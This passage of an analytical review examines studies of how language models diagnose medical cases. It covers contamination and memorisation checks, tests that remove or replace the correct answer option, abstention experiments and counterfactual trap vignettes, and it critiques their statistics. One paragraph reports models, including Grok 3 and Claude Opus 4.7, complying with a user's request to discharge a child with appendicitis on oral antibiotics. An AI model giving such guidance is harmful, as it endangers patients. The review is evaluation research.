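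Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, took this as a sign that contamination is unlikely, though not ruled out, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. "Unlikely" is too strong, as the size of the groups shows. The overall result of 78.3% means 112 successes in 143 cases, and the only way to divide them that matches both percentages is 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. From these counts,

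difference = 87/109 − 25/34 = 0.798 − 0.735 = 0.063

standard error = √(0.798 × 0.202/109 + 0.735 × 0.265/34) ≈ 0.085

95% confidence interval = 0.063 ± 1.96 × 0.085, or about −0.10 to +0.23.

The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance in samples of this size. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 23-point advantage on the older cases.

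The P value means that if the model were equally accurate on both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time. It is not the probability that recall made no difference. If recall raised accuracy by 10 points, a test with these numbers would reach significance at most about one time in five.

Even a small gap can be consistent with a lot of recall, because remembering a case raises the score only if the model would otherwise have missed it. Suppose o1-preview would have listed the correct diagnosis in 73.5% of the older cases with no memory of them, but it remembered a fraction *m* of those cases and always listed the diagnosis it remembered. Its accuracy on the older cases would then be 0.735 + 0.265*m*, which equals the observed 0.798 when *m* ≈ 0.24. Remembering about a quarter of the older cases would therefore explain the gap, but chance could easily produce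 the same gap if the model remembered none.

Adding more old cases would barely reduce the uncertainty, since most of it comes from the 34 new ones. Even with a thousand old cases, the margin of error would be about 15 points. Narrowing it to 5 points would take about 550 cases in each group, and the journal publishes fewer than 40 suitable cases a year. Comparing only first-place diagnoses would have been somewhat more sensitive, because o1-preview failed to rank the correct diagnosis first about half the time, so recall could have improved its score more.

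The two groups also contain different patients. Newer cases that happened to be easier would hide a recall effect, and harder ones would look like one. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the same questions to versions of a model from before and after the answers became public. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of survey forecasting, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 3 Haiku, whose training ended before the survey results appeared, had an average error of 7.3 percentage points. Two later versions had errors of 5.1 and 8.3 points. That spread shows a drawback of the method, since model versions differ in much more than their training data.

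In March 2026, Lopez, Everett and colleagues repeated the cutoff comparison with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They used 61 NEJM cases from January 2024 to January 2026 and ran each one 20 times on 21 variants of eight models. They calculated how often each variant listed the correct diagnosis in each case. They then shuffled the labels marking cases as before or after the cutoff, to see how often chance alone would give the older cases as big an advantage as the real labels did. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no consistent advantage for cases from before the cutoff.

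This makes a very large recall effect across all the models less likely. It is weak evidence about any single model, because each had at most 61 cases to divide between the two groups, fewer than half as many as o1-preview had. Running a case 20 times makes the result for that case more precise but doesn't add any patients. Because every variant answered the same 61 cases, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

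### Unpublished cases

Instead of comparing old and new cases, researchers can use cases that have never been public. Brodeur and colleagues used six such vignettes from a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Researchers have kept these vignettes unreleased so that models can't memorise them. Graders marked the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for physicians using conventional resources such as web searches.

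The estimated lead over those physicians was 20 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 41. allenlimd counts this among the results where the model's advantage is "small or absent", which repeats the mistake of treating a non-significant difference as no difference. Both models scored highly on vignettes that were almost certainly not in their training data. Lopez and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same six vignettes, and it listed the correct diagnosis in every run on five of them and in 90% of runs on the sixth. The models evidently did not need to recall these cases to diagnose them, although six vignettes are a very small sample.

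The emergency department experiment is larger and closer to practice. Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients admitted from the emergency room at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The full o1 model and two senior physicians read the same text from each chart at three points and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and for most lists they said they couldn't tell. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

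| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (a nurse's first assessment) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The models probably did not produce these results by recalling published cases, because the charts were private. Models and physicians were both limited to five diagnoses, which also answers most of the objection about long lists. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Narang (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, said the models' performance holds with real clinical data and is not just an artefact of vignettes. As far as recall is concerned, the emergency results support his claim much better than the cutoff test does.

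But with real charts, o1 could sometimes have taken a different shortcut by copying a diagnosis that someone else had already made. According to the preprint, the triage text included a presumptive diagnosis, and the admission text included the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. The two physicians could have done the same, so the comparison with them is fair, but the 81.6% partly reflects other people's reasoning.

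### Asking a model to finish the record

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) presents a test built from 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Li, Guo and colleagues note that the database's text circulates widely, so they checked directly whether models had memorised it. They cut radiology reports off halfway through the findings and asked three models to continue them. A model that had memorised a report should reproduce the missing text.

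Radiologists use many stock phrases, so some overlap is likely without any memory of the report. As a control, Li and colleagues also compared each continuation with a randomly chosen report from the same database. The table gives the rate of exact ten-token matches with the real ending and the average length, in tokens, of the longest matching run. No model produced a ten-token match with the control.

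| Model | Ten-token matches: real ending | Longest run: control | Longest run: real ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0% | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Li and colleagues conclude that this is too little evidence to establish memorisation, but enough that they can't rule out earlier exposure for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The longest match was 12 tokens, which could still be a stock phrase, and the samples for those two models were small.

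The control is also rather easy to beat. After reading half of a head scan report, a model will probably continue with phrases about the head, while the random report may describe a chest X-ray. A model could therefore exceed the control partly by understanding the first half. Nemotron's results fit this explanation, since its longest runs also exceeded the control even though it produced no ten-token match. Another report on the same kind of scan, with similar findings, would be a stricter control.

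Li and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result from such a probe cannot exclude exposure that changed a model's behaviour without leaving text it can recite. A model might also be able to recite a report and still not use that memory when making a diagnosis.

They offer two reasons to think that contamination did not drive their main results. The first is that Nemotron, which showed no signal, was not the weakest model they tested. This is not very reassuring, because Nemotron found the fewest diagnoses of the three models they probed. The second reason is more persuasive. Models that remembered the patients should have been able to name diagnoses that the record doesn't state. But without extra training on these records, the models found 37–65% of the diagnoses that appeared word for word in the record and only 3–31% of those they had to infer, which looks more like copying from the record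 than recall.

### Cases newer than the model

The dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) based one of its two question sets entirely on cases that could not have been in its models' training data. The researchers collected 1,372 case reports with a publication year of 2025 or later, after the training cutoffs of all five models they tested. But the publication year often refers to the printed issue, and the text may have been online months earlier. The researchers therefore looked up the earliest date each report was public in any form, including as a preprint, and removed 96 reports (7%) that had appeared before 2025.

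They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the remaining reports as vignettes without the diagnosis. Automated checks rejected 477 of the 1,538 draft questions, nearly all because the text revealed the answer. The final set had 998 questions from 893 reports, with no answer options. On the 437 questions the researchers used to compare models, GPT-5 answered 77.1% correctly, compared with 55.1% for Mistral Large 2, 51.3% for Llama 4, 46.5% for Qwen 2.5 and 37.5% for Gemma 3.

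Recall of the particular case can have contributed very little to a model's accuracy on the new cases. GPT-5's accuracy on them is high, so its success on published dermatology cases doesn't have to come from remembering them. Unlike the before-and-after comparison, this design can't estimate how much recall adds to a model's score on older cases. GPT-5 scored 92.7% on the study's other set, which came from existing exam questions. That is 16 points higher than on the new cases, but the exam questions were multiple-choice, so the difference is not a measure of recall.

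A correct diagnosis of a new case could still come from remembering similar ones. A patient whose case appeared last month usually has a disease that doctors have described for decades, and the findings may fit a case template the model has already learned. Cutoff dates, private charts and continuation probes don't rule this out. The 437 dermatology questions are especially open to it because Chanda and colleagues kept a question only if an automated search of 7,936 case reports from 2004 to 2024 found enough information to answer it, as judged by a separate model. When the models could read the reports the search found, Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.2%, while GPT-5's rose only from 77.1% to 80.5%. GPT-5 may have gained less because it had already learned much of what those reports contain. It may well have recognised a rash from earlier descriptions of other patients, even though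 it can't have remembered a patient whose case first appeared in 2025.

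## Expecting a familiar answer: tests that take it away

A multiple-choice question also lets a model recognise the answer itself. Suppose an exam describes the young woman with abdominal pain and offers four diagnoses: ectopic pregnancy, appendicitis, kidney stone and ovarian torsion (a twisted ovary). A model that has often seen "appendicitis" alongside findings like hers can pick it from the list without considering the other three. If "None of the other answers" replaces "appendicitis", the patient still has the same disease, but the model can answer correctly only by rejecting all three remaining diagnoses.

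*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposed this substitution as a general way to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. Earlier studies had also put "None of the above" into tests, and researchers in mathematics had changed the numbers in known problems. The new version was attractive because a script could apply it to any subject. After the substitution, the correct option shares no word or concept with the question, so a model can't find it by associating the two.

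They tested it on 13,346 questions from MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and on 950 Spanish university-entrance questions that had never been public. On average, the 16 models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private set. On the English MMLU questions, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66% to 9%.

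Sánchez Salido and colleagues read the larger fall on the public questions as a sign of memorisation. But the models also lost half their accuracy on questions they are very unlikely to have seen, so memory of particular questions can't explain most of the fall. They also conclude that models fell further in each test's original language, where memory should help most. But the average fall was slightly larger in translation, at 58.4% for MMLU in Spanish compared with 56.9% in the original English. Lost memory alone doesn't explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% either. A model that no longer remembered the answer would guess and score about 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo must have been avoiding "None of the other answers".

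### Six models on 68 medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues applied the test to medicine in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a research letter published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2025. They made the substitution in 100 MedQA questions. A clinician then checked whether "None of the other answers" was correct in each question and found that it was in only 68. Exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, so when the best option is removed, the second best may be defensible. If the young woman's list had included mesenteric adenitis (swollen lymph nodes in the abdomen, which can mimic appendicitis), a model that chose it would not have been clearly wrong.

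The team asked six models, all now superseded, to reason step by step through both versions of the 68 questions.

| Model | Original | Right answer replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

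(The letter's text attaches three of these falls to the wrong models, but the counts in its table are consistent.)

The large falls are too big to be chance. DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six questions is borderline. An exact test gives P = 0.03 if it lost six and gained none, and P = 0.07 if it lost seven and gained one. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, held up best, as they did in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' study.

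Bedi and colleagues argue that a lower score on the new version suggests pattern matching, because both versions require the same clinical reasoning and a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both. Equal performance is a doubtful expectation, because even though the reasoning about the patient is the same, in the new version the model must also decide that every option is bad enough to reject.

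### Picking the best option and rejecting them all

To see why this is a separate task, suppose a model weighs the young woman's findings and assigns these invented probabilities: appendicitis 85%, ovarian torsion 6%, kidney stone 3%, ectopic pregnancy 1%, and anything else 5%. In the original question, it picks appendicitis, the most probable diagnosis. Without "appendicitis" on the list, the three remaining diagnoses total 10%, so "None of the other answers" has a 90% probability of being right.

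However, a model that assumes one of the listed diagnoses is correct will compare them only with each other. Torsion then has 6 parts in 10, or 60%, and looks like a reasonable answer. This model has weighed the findings just as well as one that rejects the list, but it lacks a threshold, a probability below which even the best option isn't good enough. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) describes this behaviour in its title.

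In most exams, it is sensible to assume that one of the listed diseases is correct. Suppose "None of the other answers" is correct once in every 50 times it appears, which gives starting odds of 1 to 49. If the findings favour it by a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%, so the model should still choose a listed disease. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn in training how rarely this option is right. A model could follow that exam pattern and still diagnose patients from the evidence.

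A model that can add correctly may still fail to object when every answer it is offered is wrong. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models easy sums with two possible answers and told them to reply only with A or B. GPT-4o always chose the right answer when there was one, but never objected when both were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 0.1% of the time, but 99% of the time after a warning that the answer might not be listed. The warning can't have taught it to add, so the failure clearly had nothing to do with arithmetic. Objecting was harder in this test than in the one by Bedi and colleagues, because a model had to disobey an instruction instead of choosing an option.

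People have the same trouble. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students averaged 61% on ordinary questions and 42% when "None of the above" was correct. Their drop was between those of o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the exams were different.

### Controls that could separate the accounts

One control is to replace a wrong option with "None of the above" and keep the right one. Tam and colleagues did this with 28 models on MMLU questions, and scores stayed close to the originals. When the phrase replaced the right option, scores fell by 30–50%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 90.8% to 65.7%. So the mere presence of the phrase doesn't confuse models. But the control can't distinguish pattern matching from a missing threshold, because a model with either weakness would still find the right answer when it was available.

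Mixing questions where "none" is right with questions where it is wrong reveals more about the model's threshold for choosing it. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, using a range of mostly non-medical benchmarks. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" in 58% of the questions where "none" was right and only about 6% of those where it was wrong, which indicates a cautious threshold. The effect of that caution can be estimated with signal detection theory, a standard method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the willingness to say so. If the model's sense of how badly the options fit follows two bell curves of equal width, one for each kind of question, a neutral threshold would have raised the 58% to about 81% and the 6% to about 19%. On that assumption, the cautious threshold caused more than half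 of the missed rejections.

Training can also move the threshold for choosing "none". Tam and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3 8B on its own successful and unsuccessful answers to questions that included "none" options. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was wrong. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed (63.2% and 63.6%). The model seems to have learned when to reject a list without learning much more about the subjects.

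The more useful control removes the list and asks for a free-text answer. The table shows how three kinds of model should respond to the same question.

| What the model does | Original list | "None" replaces a wrong option | "None" replaces the right option | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the answer in the list | Right | Right | Wrong | Often wrong |
| Works out the answer but rarely rejects a whole list | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
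| Works out the answer and rejects a list without it | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Only the last column separates the first two. Bedi and colleagues had no free-text condition, so their falls fit either.

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) have since run the free-text half of this comparison on much newer models in *From Small to Large*. In September 2026 they gave 12 models 2,576 medical questions with and without the answer options, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the free-text answers. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%.

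Some of that 31-point fall is the loss of lucky guesses. A model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 0.509 + 0.491/4, or about 63%, which accounts for 12 points. The other 19 include any help the models got from recognising or eliminating options. They also include marks lost on questions that make little sense without a list, such as those asking which of several statements is true, because Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question. Raman and colleagues removed questions that referred to their options and still found that most large models scored 30–40 points higher with the list. But their automatic marking of free text was strict and may have rejected some correct answers.

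So current models do get help from the list, and it is reasonable to suspect that recognition explains part of what Bedi and colleagues saw. Measuring how much would require running all four columns on the same questions.

Even a model that was right in every column might not be reasoning from the evidence, because none of these edits changes the patient's findings. A model could match the young woman to its appendicitis template, notice that appendicitis isn't in the list, and correctly choose "None of the other answers" without giving any weight to her pregnancy test. Testing whether a model uses her findings requires editing them.

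### Five models that were free to abstain

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, took 500 questions from MedQA and 490 from AfriMed-QA, a benchmark drawn from medical schools across Africa. They removed the right answer from half the questions in each set, without replacing it or telling the models which questions had changed. The instructions allowed a model to abstain by leaving its choice empty and giving a code for the reason. In a second run, a safety prompt said the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

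The table shows how often each model chose an option anyway, on the 250 MedQA and 245 AfriMed-QA questions with no right answer.

| Model | MedQA | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

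These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the paper doesn't describe a clinician checking the remaining options, and some questions may still have had an acceptable answer. If 32% of the MedQA questions did, as Bedi and colleagues' check suggests, and the models always chose that answer, the rates on the questions with no acceptable answer would be 34–72% instead of 55–81%.

The safety prompt lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but also lost accuracy on the intact questions, so it may simply have become more reluctant to answer. The other four models lost an average of only 1 point on those questions. They could evidently tell many of the defective lists from the intact ones, but did not act on the difference without the safety prompt.

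Handler and colleagues call the behaviour premature closure. The term fits these questions poorly because the vignettes contain as much evidence as before, and only the list of answer options is flawed. The rates also don't measure recognition, because the intact and altered sets contain different questions. A model that chose a wrong option on an altered question may never have known the right answer.

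DeepSeek-R1's results in the two medical studies suggest that the format of the refusal matters a great deal. In Bedi and colleagues' test, the model could reject the other options by choosing "None of the other answers", and it did so 84% of the time. In Handler and colleagues' test, it had to leave the choice empty, and it did so 22% of the time. The questions in this second test weren't screened for acceptable answers among the remaining options, but that can't account for the difference. Even if 32% of the questions had such an answer, the model would have rejected the options in only about a third of the others. The studies used different questions and possibly different releases of the model, but a change in how well it reasons about patients is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

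In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from published clinical challenges in *JAMA* journals and added one of three differently worded ways to abstain. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% of the time and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. The cases and the wrong options were the same throughout. Guo and colleagues argue that pattern matching can't be the whole explanation, because models abstained less often as the wording gave them less authority. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which rewards agreeable answers, but did not test that. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since "I don't know" is an odd choice for a model that has confidently ruled out every other option.

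Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended requests, one of which shows compliance more plainly than any multiple-choice result. A user described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes sending the child home with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 gave inappropriate guidance on 59% of 191 adversarial requests of this kind, the lowest rate of the five models, although it had been the worst at rejecting defective lists. The two tests evidently don't measure a single tendency to answer too soon.

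### Questions the model has already solved

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), Kim and Jung first checked whether a model could answer each question by asking it several times with the right option present. They kept only the questions that the model got right every time, then removed the right option and let the model abstain. Most of the questions were mathematical, with ten options each. No medical version testing the models of late 2026 appears to have been published.

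The models were explicitly told to abstain if no option was valid. Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option in 9.1% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5 and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Without that instruction, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate was above 30%.

Changing the penalty for a wrong choice made almost no difference. A right answer scored 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining scored 0. A model that believes an option is right with probability *p* gains on average by choosing it when 4*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 20%. Penalties of 0.5 and 2 points move that threshold to 11% and 33%. Models that calculated the threshold would have abstained more as the penalty rose, unless they were nearly certain whether each option was right or wrong, which is plausible in mathematics. The instruction probably had more effect because it raised the possibility that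 the answer was missing.

The remaining 9–19% is harder to explain by the wording or a lack of knowledge. It could still include questions that a model solved only with help from the list, for instance by testing each option in turn. Mathematics may also make the models look better than they would in other subjects, because they can calculate an answer and see that it isn't listed. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets also differ in size and in the number of options. Still, most diagnoses are more like the questions in the mixed set, with several options that partly fit and no calculation to check them against.

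## Matching a typical case: tests that change the deciding finding

Bedi and colleagues took the right answer off the list but did not change the patient's findings. To learn whether a diagnosis depends on those findings, researchers have to change a finding, preferably one that should overturn a diagnosis that otherwise looks obvious.

A case template, the cluster of findings that a model associates with a diagnosis, can mislead when one detail overrules the usual answer. Suppose we add to the history of the young woman with abdominal pain that a surgeon removed her appendix when she was 12. She still has the fever, the tenderness and the pain that moved from the navel. A template that counts typical features therefore gives appendicitis the same score as before, because counting has no step that lets one finding override the rest. But appendicitis is now almost impossible, although the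 stump that surgeons leave behind occasionally becomes inflamed. In Bayes' rule, the operation has a likelihood ratio close to zero, and multiplying by it makes the odds of appendicitis very low despite the other findings.

Most patients with this pain still have an appendix, so ignoring old operations would hardly lower a model's score on an ordinary exam.

Psychologists call this kind of mistake the Einstellung effect, which means persisting with a familiar solution when a detail of the problem makes it wrong. The term comes from Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 described experiments with water jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After solving several problems with this method, people had to measure out 25 units with jars of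 28, 76 and 3. The same method gives 42 here, and many people missed the correct solution, 28 − 3.

### One hundred questions with traps in them

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, tried to produce this effect in language models. Their test, mARC-QA, appeared in *Scientific Reports* that November and has 100 multiple-choice questions, each with at least one of these traps:

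- A familiar cue suggests the usual answer, but another fact in the vignette makes that answer impossible.
- The vignette seems to call for a standard diagnosis or treatment but lacks the information that would justify it. The right choice is to ask for more.
- A number, such as a laboratory value, falls near or just past a familiar cutoff, but the patient's circumstances mean that the usual cutoff doesn't apply.

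One question with the first kind of trap describes a patient who is less alert than normal and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting. Medical texts that mention this combination often go on to describe a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. The right answer is to ask for more history, because the drowsiness may be longstanding.

Suppose the drug and the drowsiness make a brain bleed as likely as all other explanations together, which is odds of 1 to 1. Someone without a brain can't bleed into it, so the likelihood ratio of "no brain" is 0 and the new odds are 1 × 0 = 0. No later finding can raise them. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible because the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, was abnormal, even though an EEG would almost certainly be abnormal in someone with no brain.

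The example has a small flaw, though GPT-4o's argument from the EEG is bad regardless. Kim and colleagues treat the missing brain as ruling out any intracranial haemorrhage, but "intracranial" means inside the skull, where blood can also collect outside the brain.

Another question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. Rechecking a doubtful reading is normally a good habit, and o1 followed it by recommending a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

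Among the best models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 answered 52% of the questions correctly, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50%, and o1 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%.

### Five doctors and some unlikely patients

Five doctors are a small sample of the profession. Kim and colleagues give the physicians' average a standard error of 5.3 points. If that reflects the differences between the five, the 95% confidence interval is 66 ± 2.78 × 5.3, or roughly 51% to 81%, and the best models fall at its lower edge. Kim and colleagues also report that the physicians' lead over every model was statistically significant, but they presumably resampled the questions and not the doctors. If so, the result shows that these five would probably beat the models on more questions of this type, but other doctors might not. The physicians also had only two hours for all the questions, or 72 seconds each, which may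 have lowered their scores.

The physicians' accuracy was 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the same 20 questions, almost exactly its overall score, so the questions that were hard for the physicians were about as hard for the model as the rest. This is consistent with the model's mistakes having a different cause, though it doesn't identify that cause.

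Kim and colleagues also use these 20 questions to argue that the test has no systematic flaws. DeepSeek-R1 was either consistently right or consistently wrong on 17 of them over 15 runs, and they reason that flawed questions would have made its answers vary. But consistency doesn't rule out an important kind of flaw, a wrong answer key, because a model that reliably found the true answer would be marked wrong every time. Their manual check of the eight questions that both the doctors and DeepSeek-R1 missed is better evidence.

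They accept that doctors are unlikely to meet these cases in practice. The missing brain is an extreme example, because nobody survives without at least a brainstem. A doctor who read this in a chart would first suspect an error, and it would not be absurd for a model to discount it. But patients who have had an appendix removed come to emergency departments every day. The scores therefore show that these models could miss an overriding detail, but give little idea of how often they would do so with real patients.

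The wrong answers may also have causes other than the traps. Each question exists only in its trapped form, so nobody knows whether a model would have answered correctly without the trap. About half the questions (53) include the option to seek more information, and models may avoid that option for the same reasons they avoid "None of the above". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their expert reviewers checked whether the questions were medically reasonable, not whether they measure the Einstellung effect.

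Newer models do better on this test, which Merenda and colleagues call MedARC-QA. In their results, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the physicians' average. But the questions became public with a February 2025 preprint of the same title, so any model trained since then may have seen them. The models in Warner and colleagues' suite, many of them small, still averaged only 37%. When Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order stayed the same, even though the order contains no information about the patient.

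### Building a counterfactual pair

A counterfactual pair supplies the missing comparison, because the model diagnoses the same patient with and without the deciding edit. If the model gets the first version right and gives the same answer to the second, lack of knowledge about the first disease can't be the reason. (Very fine-grained templates could still pass, as they could any behavioural test.)

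Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, published 5,383 such pairs that January, covering 49 diseases. They call the original version the control and the edited version the trap. The construction had four steps:

1. They began with 226,814 patients from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated cases in which each patient has a listed disease and a differential with probabilities. They kept only patients for whom the listed disease and its strongest rival were within half a percentage point of each other.
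2. A language model turned each patient's data into a first-person description.
3. A language model picked the phrase that best separated the listed disease from the rival, using only the dataset's own lists of typical findings. It then chose a finding of similar importance that was typical of the rival, and rewrote one sentence to swap them.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the edited text made the rival a plausible and likely diagnosis. The pair stayed in if at least two of them agreed.

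Four experienced physicians then reviewed 1,500 of the pairs. They answered seven yes-or-no questions about each, including whether both versions were clinically plausible and whether the edit was minimal. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of the pairs were valid, which they define as passing on all seven. That figure can't be exactly right, because only 94.3% passed on one of the seven. More importantly, the paper gives no score for doctors who diagnose the cases without knowing the intended answers, which is harder than approving a diagnosis.

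Chen and colleagues score a model with three measures. Let *N* be the number of pairs, *C* the number in which the model diagnoses the control correctly, *B* the number in which it diagnoses both versions correctly, and *K* the number in which it diagnoses the control correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the trap. Then

baseline accuracy = *C* / *N*

robust accuracy = *B* / *N*

Bias Trap Rate = *K* / *C*.

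GPT-5 had a baseline accuracy of 54.3%, a robust accuracy of 15.8% and a Bias Trap Rate of 51.9%. It therefore kept the old diagnosis in about 28% of all pairs (0.543 × 0.519), switched correctly in 15.8%, and moved to a third disease in about 10% (54.3 − 28.2 − 15.8).

| GPT-5's diagnosis of the trap, after a correct control | Share of all pairs | Share of correct controls |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the old diagnosis | 28% | 52% |
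| Switched to the new correct diagnosis | 16% | 29% |
| Moved to a third disease | 10% | 19% |

So GPT-5 changed its diagnosis almost half the time after an edit to one sentence, but often to the wrong disease.

Someone who knew the two possible diseases and tossed a coin between them for every vignette would have a baseline accuracy of 50%, a robust accuracy of 25% and a Bias Trap Rate of 50%. A trap rate of around 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that a model sticks to its first answer. It is more surprising that none of the 15 models Chen and colleagues tested individually reached a robust accuracy of 16%. Either the models often overlook the swapped finding, or it doesn't settle the diagnosis as clearly as the answer key implies.

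### Does the swapped finding decide the case?

Chen and colleagues' filter keeps patients for whom the dataset gives two diseases nearly equal probabilities. That is almost the opposite of how they describe the control, as a typical presentation in which the familiar answer is right. If the dataset's probabilities were accurate, nobody could expect to name the listed disease in more than about half of the controls. GPT-5's 54% would then be about as good as possible, and it is little evidence of how well the model diagnoses ordinary patients.

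The tie should make the trap easier than the control. Suppose the finding the edit removes is four times as common in the original disease as in the rival, and the finding it adds is four times as common in the rival. The odds of the original disease against the rival start at 1 to 1. Removing the first finding makes them 1 to 4, and adding the second makes them 1 to 16, which gives the rival a probability of 94%. If the edits were this strong, a model that kept the old diagnosis half the time would be seriously failing to weigh the evidence.

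The paper's main example suggests that some edits are weaker. A 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in, along with breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative once had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control, the man has had one too, and the answer is another pneumothorax. In the trap, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot), and the answer becomes pulmonary embolism.

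The past clot makes an embolism more likely, but the smoking and the family history still favour a pneumothorax, and a doctor would want a scan or an X-ray before choosing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a past clot is ten times as common in patients with an embolism as in patients with a pneumothorax, and that an affected relative is ten times as common in patients with a pneumothorax. The two findings then cancel out. A model that answers "pneumothorax" could have weighed everything in the vignette.

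The language-model judges would not have caught this problem. They were instructed to judge whether the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, not whether it was more likely than the old one, and they had the intended answer. All three judges were also tested themselves, which probably helped their scores because pairs whose answers they rejected were less likely to be kept. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still had high trap rates, so their role in the selection doesn't explain their poor results.

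Some evidence suggests that the models did overlook findings. In over a third of GPT-5's errors, its written reasoning never mentioned the swapped finding, according to an audit that GPT-5 itself did and human experts partly checked. If a model had considered the old clot and judged it too weak, its reasoning would probably have mentioned it. But written reasoning is only a rough guide to what produced the answer.

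The artificial patients also limit the results. The printed example lists questionnaire answers, including pain described as "heartbreaking" and "a knife stroke", with no examination or imaging. Models may handle real notes better or worse. The original patients have also been public since 2022, so a model that had memorized one could repeat the old diagnosis. The Bias Trap Rate would count this case recall as the Einstellung effect.

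### Are stronger models easier to trap?

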